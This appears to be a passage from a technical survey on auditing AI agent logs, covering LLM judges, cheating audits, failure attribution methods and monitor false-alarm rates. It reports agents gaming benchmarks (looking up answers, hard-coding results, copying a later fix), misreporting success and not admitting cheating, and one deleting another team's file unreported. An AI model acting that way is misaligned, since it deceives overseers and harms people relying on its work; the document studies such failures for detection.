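The best-known problem found with Docent was in another part of tau-bench. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total. One agent, taken from tau-bench's official code, had worked examples in its prompt. The logs showed that some of these examples were tasks from the benchmark itself. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they dropped the agent from their results. They could not have detected the leak from the agent's score, because a capable agent might have earned the same score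 without seeing any of the tasks beforehand.

Docent also flagged agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online, wrote made-up results into their code to pass tests, or booked flights with the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues read a sample of the flagged logs to check Docent's precision. Such a sample can't show what Docent missed, so the true counts may be higher.

On two of the benchmarks, almost every run contained at least one failed tool call, including successful runs. A judge looking for harmful tool failures therefore has to distinguish them from errors the agent noticed and fixed.

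### How accurate the judges are

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four Inspect Scout scanners. Each scanner looks for one kind of fault in a benchmark and rates a run from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a fault that affects the result). A rating of 2 or more counts as a flag. The researchers finished the scanners on one set of runs and then compared them with human labels on another.

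| Fault | GPT-5.4: precision | GPT-5.4: recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6: precision | Claude Sonnet 4.6: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent could guess the answer | 62% | 93% | 69% | 44% |
| The agent had access to the answer | 39% | 70% | 62% | 42% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 37% | 25% | 31% | 45% |
| A tool or the environment was broken | 16% | 74% | 12% | 17% |

The combined score, F1, ranged from 0.74 for the GPT-5.4 scanner for guessing to 0.14 for the Sonnet 4.6 scanner for broken tools. Accuracy is misleading here too, because the GPT-5.4 scanner for broken tools was 88% accurate even though about five in six of its flags were wrong.

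Broken tools were hard to judge because the scanners lacked information about what the benchmark's designers had intended. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, deliberately leaves software packages uninstalled. GPT-5.4 often flagged this as a fault, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly treated it as part of the task. In a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged the ordinary conversation with the customer as leaked information. A team can add such facts to its rubric only after it notices the error.

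These figures are rough. Only ten of the runs that people checked had a confirmed tool fault, so GPT-5.4's recall, estimated at 74%, could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. The reviewers could see the scanners' output, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. Mohl and colleagues did little to optimize the scanners and consider the results a lower bound. Newer models may also do better.

Even so, the scanners found real problems. In one coding run, the agent searched the project's history, found the fix a human developer had later written, and copied it, including the comments. In a CORE-Bench run, the agent was supposed to run three scripts and read the labels off the resulting graph, but it took the labels from the plotting code without running the scripts.

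The log also limits what a judge can detect. A judge reading the refund run sees the same ambiguous empty list as anyone else. Language models, like people, also often fail to notice that someone has altered a log.

### How many logs people have to read

Validating a judge takes more human reading than teams might expect, especially when failures are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in 5% of runs and a person notices it 80% of the time. The person has a 4% chance of finding the fault in any one log, and about a 5% chance (0.96<sup>75</sup>) of not finding it in any of 75 logs. After 75 clean logs, a team can therefore be fairly confident that the fault affects fewer than 5% of runs. If a judge with 50% recall reads the logs instead, the team needs about 120 clean logs for the same confidence.

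Measuring the judge's recall takes much longer. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a usable figure requires about 100 confirmed cases of the fault. To find that many, people have to read about 1,000 logs if one run in ten has the fault, or about 200,000 if one in 2,000 does, as in the earlier sampling example.

A team can save time by reading a larger share of the flagged logs than of the unflagged ones, provided it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 runs. People find a real failure in 15 of the 25 flagged logs they read and in one of the 25 unflagged logs. In this sample, the judge caught 15 of 16 failures, or 94%. But each flagged log in the sample represents four runs, and each unflagged log represents 36. The best estimate is therefore that the judge caught 60 failures and missed 36, a recall of 63%.

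A second failure among the 25 unflagged logs would have lowered that estimate to 45%. Teams should therefore report the uncertainty along with the recall, and always read some unflagged logs.

### Insecure code that passes its tests

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, combined automatic screening with human reading to study one type of silent failure, in which a run's code passes the available functional checks but is insecure. They gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, such as MetaGPT and OpenHands, and obtained 1,030 valid runs.

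Two programs searched for dangerous patterns in the code that passed its tests and flagged 252 runs. The researchers read these and confirmed 170 silent failures, 39 of which had a partial defense that an attacker might get around. In one typical case, the agent had to stop outsiders from inserting their own commands into a program. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless input, so the code passed.

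One researcher did most of the reading. A second independently labeled 35 cases. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough to trust the broad pattern, though individual cases remain debatable.

The 170 failures are 16.5% of the runs, but this isn't an estimate of how often coding agents fail silently. The researchers chose many of the tasks to find more examples of particular failures, and they didn't read runs that the programs had passed. Every framework also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

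In most of the failures from multi-agent frameworks, one agent's role was to review the others' work, but it rarely flagged the security problem. In one example, the reviewer checked the program against a plan that had left out the security requirement. An LLM judge with a rubric based on the same plan would probably make the same mistake, so the rubric should start from the user's request.

### Cheating rates and their labels

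An agent that cheats on a task often appears to have completed it, and asking it afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the current share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

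Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check of the outcome alone would have passed the run because the space was free.

The rates are only as reliable as the labeling, and the tracker's overview doesn't specify who or what labeled the runs. At most 0.8% of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs can be false alarms, since only 0.8% were labeled as cheating. If the labeling was similar for every model, errors can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. But the scores don't show how much cheating the labels missed. If they caught only half of Astra's cheating and raised no false alarms, its true rate would be 1.6%.

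NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators who can't share their logs to publish how they reviewed them. In its own audit, people confirmed each reported case of cheating, but NIST warns that its tool may have missed others.

The way logs are read may greatly affect how much cheating an audit finds. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs on cybersecurity tasks, each reviewed individually. With the ordinary prompt, agents had cheated in 37.1% of the runs they passed, or about 15% of all runs. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and setups, so closer reading may explain only part of the difference.

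Test scenarios also don't show how often agents cheat in everyday work. Zhang's figures come closer because they are from 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of those sessions.

### Whether the reading is worth it

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to reading logs. Their group includes people from Transluce and Meridian Labs, who have a stake in whether those objections hold.

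Better benchmarks reduce the need to read run logs, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that no designer can foresee every shortcut. They are replying to critics who think evaluators should build better benchmarks instead, because a score should be enough if the task has no loopholes and the grader is correct. Kouremetis's results support Kirgis and colleagues. Stricter prompts against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Reading logs can also improve benchmarks. Researchers found faults in tau-bench this way, and its designers can now fix them.

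Others argue that agents should be judged by outcomes, so success by an unexpected route still counts. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where a shortcut may not work. This is convincing for a leaked answer, but less so as an argument against all shortcuts. In one run that Mohl and colleagues examined, an agent broke into a program with a secret key it had apparently memorized from its training data. Neither the scanners nor the human reviewer could determine whether this was cheating, and a real attacker could have done the same. Outside benchmarks, the case for judging by outcomes is strongest where the outcome can be checked completely. For example, the shop can find refunds that exceed an order's price by comparing the two amounts, without a judge.

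The last objection is that judges also make mistakes and cost money. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behavior in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than doing extra runs. They are probably right about cost. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on runs that produced 2.5 billion tokens. At the GPT-5 input price they list, a judge could read all those tokens once for about $3,100, plus the cost of its answers.

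Their reply on mistakes is weaker, because an easier task can still be too hard, as the scanners for broken tools showed. Errors matter most in production, where failures are rare. The lowest false-alarm rate among Mohl and colleagues' single-model scanners was 3%. In the earlier sampling example, a judge with that rate would raise about 3,000 false alarms for 50 silent failures. A team would do better to give the judge only the runs already selected through outcome checks, complaints or random sampling. When the team finds a new kind of failure in the random sample, it can often write a rule for it and apply it to every run.

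## Finding the step where a failure began

Once a team knows that a run failed, it has to find the agent and step responsible so that it knows what to repair. This is called *failure attribution*. The most obvious problem in the log is often not the cause. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which several agents had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula in early 2024, and gave the wrong answer. A small model that read the log attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. The actual cause was at step 2, when the browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date, but the evidence for this appeared only at step 11.

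### Three meanings of "the responsible step"

Researchers use at least three definitions, and these can point to different steps of the same run:

| Target | Definition | In the refund run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First wrong state | The step that first puts something false into the run | The lookup (`b47e`), which returns an empty list for an order that already has a refund |
| Decisive error | The earliest step whose correction would have saved the run | The lookup, if a tool's result can be corrected; otherwise probably the model call that requests the payment (`0d65`) |
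| First unrecoverable step | The step after which the agent can no longer succeed | The payment (`e913`), because neither of the agent's tools can take the money back |

The first wrong state shows what to repair, here the wrapper that hides timeouts. A check placed as late as the first unrecoverable step could still have prevented the damage.

AgenTracer defines the decisive error in a failed run τ as the earliest step t at which replacing the action with a′, then executing everything after it again, makes the run succeed. Formally, it is the smallest t for which Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 1, where R(τ, t, a′) is the run that results from the replacement and Ω is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one.

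Taken literally, this can identify a correct step as the start of the failure. If the refund agent had asked an employee about order 1182 instead of calling the lookup tool, the shop wouldn't have paid twice, but calling the tool was still the right decision. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring the step to be both wrong and decisive.

Data formats also affect which step is identified as the start of a failure. Luo and colleagues file each tool result under the model step that requested it, so a false lookup result would count as an error in that step even if the request was reasonable. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers only the model's own actions.

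In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the first unrecoverable failure, but their annotators mark the earliest failure "from which the agent does not recover". An agent can fail to recover from an error it could still have corrected. In the refund run, the annotators' rule would therefore select the lookup rather than the payment.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Two benchmarks from 2025 showed how hard it was to trace a failure to its source. One of them, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%.

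*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set the broader task of finding every error in a trace and assigning each to a category. It used 148 OpenTelemetry traces of agents that answered research questions (from the GAIA benchmark) or fixed software bugs (from SWE-bench). Four annotators marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint score of 11%, which requires both the location and the category to be right. The bug-fixing traces averaged over 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process every trace.

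Scores on both benchmarks have since risen considerably:

| Test | What has to be right | Best in the benchmark's own paper (2025) | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When | Agent | 53.5% | 69.6% |
| Who&When | Exact step | 14.2% | 46.7% |
| TRAIL, research questions | Location and category | 18.3% | 61.6% |
| TRAIL, bug fixes | Location and category | 5.0% | 63.8% |

The 2026 figures for Who&When come from Luo and colleagues, who got the best agent score with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the best step score with GLM-5.3-Flash. They gave the models the correct answer to each task, which a team investigating a real failure may not have. Zhang and colleagues had already reported an agent score of about 69% in 2025, also with the answers supplied.

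Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), who work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation software, report the TRAIL figures in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. Their joint score is the share of reported errors that match an annotation, so it doesn't penalize a method for missing errors. Their F1 score for error categories, which does count misses, was also higher than every earlier result, at 0.55 on the research questions and 0.70 on the bug fixes.

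### Reading the log whole or in parts

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask which step caused the failure. Two other methods split the log up. In *step-by-step* reading, the model is shown one more step at a time and stops when it flags a step as the decisive error. In *binary search*, the model chooses which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

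Luo and colleagues compared these methods on all 184 Who&When runs. Their own method, CoLFA, works backwards from the final result. It follows handoffs between agents and distinctive values, such as an unusual number, that reappear in later steps. The model then receives the connected steps in detail, along with a short overview of the whole run.

| Method | Exact step, GLM-5.3-Flash | Exact step, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Tokens per run |
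| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log | 9.8% | 17.4% | about 8,000 |
| Step by step | 30.4% | 28.8% | 32,000 to 111,000 |
| Binary search | 28.3% | 7.1% | about 15,000 |
| CoLFA | 46.7% | 44.6% | about 7,000 |

Binary search is fragile because the model can't undo a wrong decision. The 58 longer runs in Who&When average 52 steps, so a search takes about six decisions. If each were right 80% of the time, all six would be right in only 26% of runs. Step-by-step reading is weaker in another way, because the model has to judge an error before it can see whether the agent later corrects it.

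Reading the whole log at once isn't necessarily the problem. Luo and colleagues also tested a method that gives the model the whole log but guides its reasoning, and with GLM-5.3-Flash it found the step where the failure began in 40.8% of runs. Newer models help too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 28.3% with the plain whole-log prompt. But on the 58 longer runs, each of the three models found the right step in only two with that prompt.

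The best methods are close in accuracy. With GLM-5.3-Flash, CoLFA was right in 86 runs and the next best method in 82, but the latter used nearly three times as many tokens. CoLFA can't identify the step where a failure began if its selection left that step out.

Madvil and colleagues divide the work further by judging each span separately. A model grades every model call on whether it reasoned soundly and followed instructions, and every tool call on whether it achieved its purpose. Other checks search the whole run for problems such as repeated calls or missing evidence.

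In one trace, an agent was supposed to find two airflow measurements in a YouTube video but invented them. Checks on individual spans found the invented numbers and a malformed tool call. Checks on the whole run found that no search had returned anything relevant.

GPT-5.4 reached the 61.6% and 63.8% joint scores when it worked this way. When it read whole traces, it scored 14.6% and 1.4%, even though Madvil and colleagues excluded traces too long for it. But judging spans separately can miss a failure. In the refund run, each span looks reasonable on its own, including the lookup that returned an empty list.

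### Checking steps against generated constraints

AgentRx, the system in Barke and colleagues' paper, gives the judge a list of specific contradictions to consider. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the log to a common format.
2. A language model writes constraints based on the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a statement that must then be true.
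3. A program or a language model checks each step against the constraints that apply and records violations with their evidence.
4. A judge reads the run and the violations, then names the critical step and the type of failure. It may disregard a violation that it considers harmless.

For example, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that the number must match the tool's result, recounted the options and flagged the step.

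Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs that people had annotated, at 20 to 24 minutes per run. The measure was the share of runs in which GPT-5 named the exact critical step:

| Runs | GPT-5 alone | With AgentRx, best setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 39 customer-service runs | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| 42 cloud-incident runs | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 44 web and file runs | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| 45 runs from two older collections | 51.9% | 61.5% |

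Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves on prior work by 75% on average, but the prior work in that comparison is a method adapted from Who&When. AgentRx gains 2 to 13 percentage points over the same judge without its additions, and the best setting differs between groups of runs. The cloud-incident runs are easy partly because half of them have three steps or fewer. A checklist of failure types helped more on those runs than the constraints did.

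Violations can also lead the judge to a symptom rather than the original error. In one web run, the coordinating agent wrongly treated a PDF as downloaded and planned the rest of its work around the file. The judge instead focused on a content filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

In the refund run, AgentRx would face the same limit as a hand-written rule, because the original log doesn't record whether the lookup completed.

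### Building a tree of states

A coding agent may read dozens of files between two edits, and a flat log gives each of these steps equal prominence. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, separate the steps that only look at something from those that change something. A step that only looks stays under the current state, while a step that makes a change starts a new state beneath it. The refund run would look like this:

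```
State 1: before the payment
├── lookup_refunds, order 1182: []
└── issue_refund, order 1182, 240 euros
    └── State 2: after the payment
        └── message to the customer
```

CodeTracer adds a short summary of intent and outcome to each node. A model then moves through the tree, requesting evidence as needed, and identifies the stage where the failure began and the faulty steps within it. In the refund run, the tree would draw attention to the payment, the only step that changed anything. The model would still have to search the earlier steps to find the lookup.

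The test data come from four agent frameworks and five models on coding and terminal tasks, and people marked the faulty steps. Scores are F1 over all the steps marked as faulty, so they aren't comparable with the exact-step scores above. CodeTracer scored 46% to 48% with three models, compared with 16% to 19% when the same models received the raw logs. It also used roughly half as many tokens. The tree accounted for about 18 points of the improvement.

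Li and colleagues then gave agents a second attempt at tasks they had failed, with the diagnosis as a hint, and every model's success rate rose. This shows the diagnosis was useful but doesn't prove it was correct, because a second attempt can succeed by luck and a hint can help just by making the agent more careful.

### Selecting a passage before diagnosing

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, go further and diagnose the failure from a single record, meaning one logged step by one agent. Their system has two parts, neither of which is a language model:

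- A *ranker* scores each record by its words and fragments of words, such as parts of tool names and error messages. It learns by comparing the faulty record in a run with the other records in that run.
- A *classifier* reads the highest-scoring record, with a few facts such as its position and the agent's identity, and names the type of error.

The main test used Who&When Pro, a collection of 6,257 failures that researchers created by injecting errors into runs. RecordRoute found the exact step in 90.9% of them, and correctly identified the agent, step and type of error together in 77.5%.

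Duan and colleagues tested whether selecting a record helped by giving the classifier the whole trace instead, while keeping the predicted agents and steps the same. The selected record contained a median of 20% of the trace's tokens. With the whole trace, joint accuracy fell by 8.18 points to 69.3%. Since the agents and steps did not change, selecting a record must have helped the classifier name the type of error. The rest of the trace apparently includes later consequences of the error that make it harder to classify.

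RecordRoute takes about 9 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor, so a team could apply it to every failed run. But it needs labeled failures to learn from, and it did much worse on agent frameworks missing from its training data. On those frameworks, it found the step where the failure began in 49.0% of runs, compared with 49.4% for always choosing the last step.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

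The methods so far look for a step that seems wrong, while *replay* tests whether that step affected the outcome. An engineer keeps everything before the step, corrects the step and lets the agent continue. If the run succeeds with the correction but keeps failing without it, that is good evidence that the step contributed to the failure.

In the refund run, the engineer would replace the empty list with the real record of the earlier refund. If the agent then declines to pay, the false result caused the second refund. Correcting only the closing message would leave the second refund in place, so the message can't be the cause.

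AgenTracer uses replay to label failed runs automatically:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution.
2. Starting with the first step, it proposes a small correction that doesn't give away the whole solution.
3. The system executes the rest of the run again.
4. If the run succeeds, that step becomes the label. Otherwise, the procedure moves on to the next step.

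Zhang and colleagues also injected errors into successful runs and kept those that then failed. Together, the two methods produced over 2,000 labeled runs from six multi-agent systems. The team used these runs to train AgenTracer-8B, a small model that uses a run's log to identify the agent and step responsible for the failure.

The trained model doesn't replay runs, so its scores measure how well it can find the failing step by reading the log. When given the correct answers, it found the exact step in 42.9% of the shorter Who&When runs and 20.7% of the longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored 40.7% and 17.2%. Without the answers, Claude did slightly better on the shorter runs, scoring 38.8% to the trained model's 37.3%.

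### Random models and irreversible tools

A model can choose differently each time, as Kraishan's undisturbed runs showed, so a replay may succeed for reasons unrelated to the correction.

Suppose a failed run has ten steps, and continuing from any of them without a correction succeeds 20% of the time. An engineer who replays the run once from each step has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of seeing at least one success by luck. A procedure that stops at the first success, as AgenTracer's does, also tends to pick steps that are too early.

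The remedy is to replay each candidate step many times, both with and without the correction. If 18 of 20 corrected replays succeed, compared with 4 of 20 uncorrected ones, the step clearly made a difference. But replaying a 100-step run once from every step means executing 5,050 steps, and doing so 20 times with a correction and 20 times without brings the total to 202,000. It is more practical to use one of the reading methods to choose a few candidates and replay only those.

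Replaying a run is harder when its tools change the outside world. Replaying the refund run against the real payment system without a correction could pay the customer another 240 euros. A new lookup would also no longer return the original result.

A test copy of the payment system avoids both problems, provided that someone can restore it to its state before the run. Saved tool results take less work to set up, but they only cover calls the agent made in the original run. If the corrected agent requests the customer's account instead of paying, the log contains no reply to return. An engineer could have a language model invent one, but the replay would then partly test the invented reply.

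### Labels that people dispute

The scores above depend on the human labels being right. Other researchers have questioned the labels in Who&When, and some disagreements are about which error to label. In one run, the label marks an error by the coordinating agent. Barke and colleagues point out that the agent recovered from it by switching from a web browser to a file reader, and that the run became unrecoverable only later, when the agent invented a file path. Both labels can be reasonable, but a method that names one step can match only one of them.

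Madvil and colleagues report that TRAIL's labels are inconsistent in places. In one trace, a model repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span in steps 4 and 5 but to the model's span in steps 6 and 7. A judge that always assigned it to the model's span, because the model had written the arguments, would have lost points on steps 4 and 5. Some categories also overlap. The annotators labeled one skipped search as both "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance".

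Clear rules reduce disagreement about where a failure began, but they don't eliminate it. CodeTracer's annotators worked backward from the failing test, looking for the step that had led to each problem, until they found no earlier error. When two people labeled the same runs, their Cohen's kappa for the critical step was 0.73.

A short list of candidate steps is therefore often more useful than a single answer. On runs from one of the agent systems in TraceElephant, ReCast ranked the labeled step first in 35.7% of cases and among its top five in 78.0%. An engineer can read five steps in a few minutes and judge which one to repair.

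### From injected to natural failures

Injected errors are easy to label because the researchers know where they put each one. But methods that score well on injected errors haven't done as well on natural failures. The table shows how often each method identified the exact step where a failure began. ReCast, which ranks steps using a language model's internal activations, has separate results for two of TraceElephant's agent systems, while RecordRoute's figure covers all three.

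| Method | Who&When Pro (injected) | TraceElephant (natural) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RecordRoute | 90.9% | 27.1% |
| ReCast | 91.4% | 35.7% and 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 63.6% | 29.4% and 15.9% |
| Random guess | 25.7% | 12.6% and 5.9% |

Part of the drop comes from length. The injected failures average six records and the natural ones 27 steps, so the natural failures have more wrong answers to choose from. The trained methods also had far fewer examples of natural failures to learn from, or none from the same benchmark. This shortage can't explain the whole drop, because GPT-5.6 Luna received no such training and its score fell too.

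Injected errors may also leave recognizable traces in the text. When Duan and colleagues hid the task and masked the content words of each record, RecordRoute still found the step in 86.8% of the injected failures. They present this as a strength of the method, but with most of the meaning hidden, RecordRoute may be recognizing how the injected text is written, which would not help with natural failures.

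Some natural failures also have no faulty record for an annotator to select. In the runs that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues diagnosed by hand, the most common problem was that the agent had not properly checked its work. A missing check leaves no text, so the annotator has to decide at which step the agent should have made it.

A team choosing a method should therefore test the candidates on its own failed runs. Fifty labeled runs are enough to distinguish a method that finds the step where the failure began 90% of the time from one that finds it 30% of the time, but too few to distinguish 30% from 35%.

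## What logs cannot show in long runs

The refund run has only two tool calls, so an engineer can read its whole log in a few minutes. A run of a thousand calls leaves far more evidence, but nobody reads all of it, and some important information is never logged.

### How long runs have become

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have reached a *time horizon* of up to 27 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The researchers work for METR, which tests AI models, and most of their tasks involve software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

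A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent runs for 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under other assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size could put the 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

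The number of steps varies even more. Huo and colleagues note that resolving an issue in a software project often takes an agent more than 40 steps, and that a business agent might make hundreds of calls across several sub-agents. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens. But Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, so very long runs may still be the exception in production.

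Length can itself be a sign of trouble, because repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80.

Small error rates matter more in long runs. If each step is right 99% of the time and nobody repairs mistakes, the chance of a run without errors falls below half at 69 steps. Agents do repair some mistakes, and Wang and colleagues use a simple model with invented numbers to show how much this helps. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance per step of recovering, about 60% survive. The difference shows why it matters whether anyone notices an error while the run continues.

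### Errors that the log already contradicted

To find out how often someone notices an error, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most come from Who&When, a collection of failed runs used in much of the work on failure attribution. A separate instance of the language model Claude read each log from start to finish and filled in a 38-field form. Each instance recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, the step where the failure became visible, any evidence against the error, and any response to it.

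| Finding | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Where the fault entered | Median of 18% of the way through the run |
| Distance from there to the symptom | Median of 67% of the run |
| Log contained evidence against the error before the failure | 68 of 95 runs (72%) |
| Nobody acted on that evidence | 60 of those 68 runs (88%) |
| Someone or something flagged a deviation | 29 of 95 runs (31%) |
| A response fully removed the error | None |

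The first two rows cover only the 88 runs from Who&When.

In 41 of the 60 runs with ignored evidence, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued as before. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26%, it invented a fact, a result or a placeholder value.

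Agents or tools responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error.

Wang and colleagues also happened to find that in 26 of the 58 hand-built Who&When runs (45%), a content filter at the model's provider rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended its work. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human annotators blamed the orchestrator in four of the 25 runs and another agent, mostly the web surfer, in the other 21. An engineer who followed their labels might try to improve the web surfer instead of making the harness report the crash.

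This kind of failure is easy to remedy. The harness can record who wrote the final answer and why the run ended, and evaluators can count crashed runs separately. A program can find such crashes only if the harness logs the provider's error, as it did here.

### How much the study supports

The content-filter result is the most reliable because it comes from a text search of all 184 Who&When logs. The other results depend on Claude's reading, and no person independently annotated a sample of the same runs. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs.

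In the one indirect comparison with human readers, Claude placed the start of the failure within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs, but in only 45% of the longer, hand-built ones. Some disagreement is reasonable, since Claude was looking for the earliest fault and the human annotators for the decisive one. Claude chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11.

The choice of runs also affects the results. Claude recorded only faults that led to the final failure, which usually excludes faults that an agent fully repaired. It is therefore unsurprising that no response removed the error, and this doesn't show that agents never recover. Wang and colleagues found several cases in which an agent repaired the error that the human label marked, and the run then failed for another reason.

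The 88% figure has a similar bias, because a run may succeed if the agent acts on the evidence in time, and a collection of failures would then leave it out. Evidence is also easier to recognize when the reader knows the run failed. Researchers would need to annotate successful runs in the same way to learn how accurately they can predict failure from ignored evidence.

The biggest gap for long runs is in the sample. Wang and colleagues excluded seven logs of more than 200,000 characters (about 50,000 tokens at four characters per token), reasoning that neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass. But some models could already process the much longer bug-fixing traces in TRAIL in 2025, so the limit was lower than it needed to be. Among the remaining runs, the hand-built ones had a median of 33 steps and the others a median of nine. Whether errors also enter early in runs of 1,000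 steps is still unknown.

### False alarms add up

Automatically checking every call could catch evidence that agents overlook, but even a small error rate per call produces many errors over a long run. A check that wrongly flags 1% of sound calls raises about ten false alarms for every 1,000 sound calls.

| Calls in a sound run | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
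| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

If a run of 1,000 calls contains one real fault and the check catches it, an engineer sees about 10 false alarms and one real one. If only one run in 2,000 has a fault, the team gets about 20,000 false alarms for each real one.

To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% in an error-free run of 1,000 calls, a check must wrongly flag no more than about one call in 20,000. Showing that it is this accurate takes about 60,000 error-free calls in a row without a false alarm.

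These figures assume that each call is equally likely to set off a false alarm, independently of the others. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. A check based on a mistaken assumption about one tool may flag every call to that tool, but such an error is easy to recognize and fix.

Requiring two checks to agree before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of calls and their mistakes are unrelated, they will together raise an average of 0.1 false alarms per 1,000 calls. If the second check repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the average is five per 1,000. Two language models that read the same log are likely to share some mistakes. Requiring agreement also means missing more faults, because two independent checks that each catch 90% of faults will both catch only 81%.

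Adding separate sources of evidence works better than adding more monitors that read the same source. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Zanolini of monitors that approve payments. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

A team can also check less often by using a *periodic check against the environment*, in which the harness compares the agent's current beliefs with the state of outside systems at set intervals. Checking every 50 calls means 20 checks in a run of 1,000. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the run will have 0.2 false alarms on average and an 18% chance of at least one.

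A false belief can persist for up to 50 calls before the next check, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. Actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, therefore need their own check just before they happen. Even then, the state can change between the check and the action. For example, an employee could issue a refund just after the agent confirms that none exists, unless the payment system makes the check and the payment a single operation.

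Claude judged that rechecking beliefs against the environment would have reached the error in 43% of the 95 runs. Nobody has rerun those tasks with the checks in place, so this is an estimate of where they could help, and we don't know how many failures they would prevent.

### Logs too long for one reading

Someone still has to investigate each alarm in a log that may be too long to read at once. According to Huo and colleagues, the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

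A team can divide the log into parts, but some errors are visible only when two distant parts are read together. In the renamed-account run, an excerpt from the last 81 turns would show only an agent waiting for a colleague's reply. To spot the mistake, the reader would also need the much earlier message header, which showed that the agent had written to someone else.

People don't necessarily do better. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 participants overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects, because their checks weren't designed to expose a particular problem.

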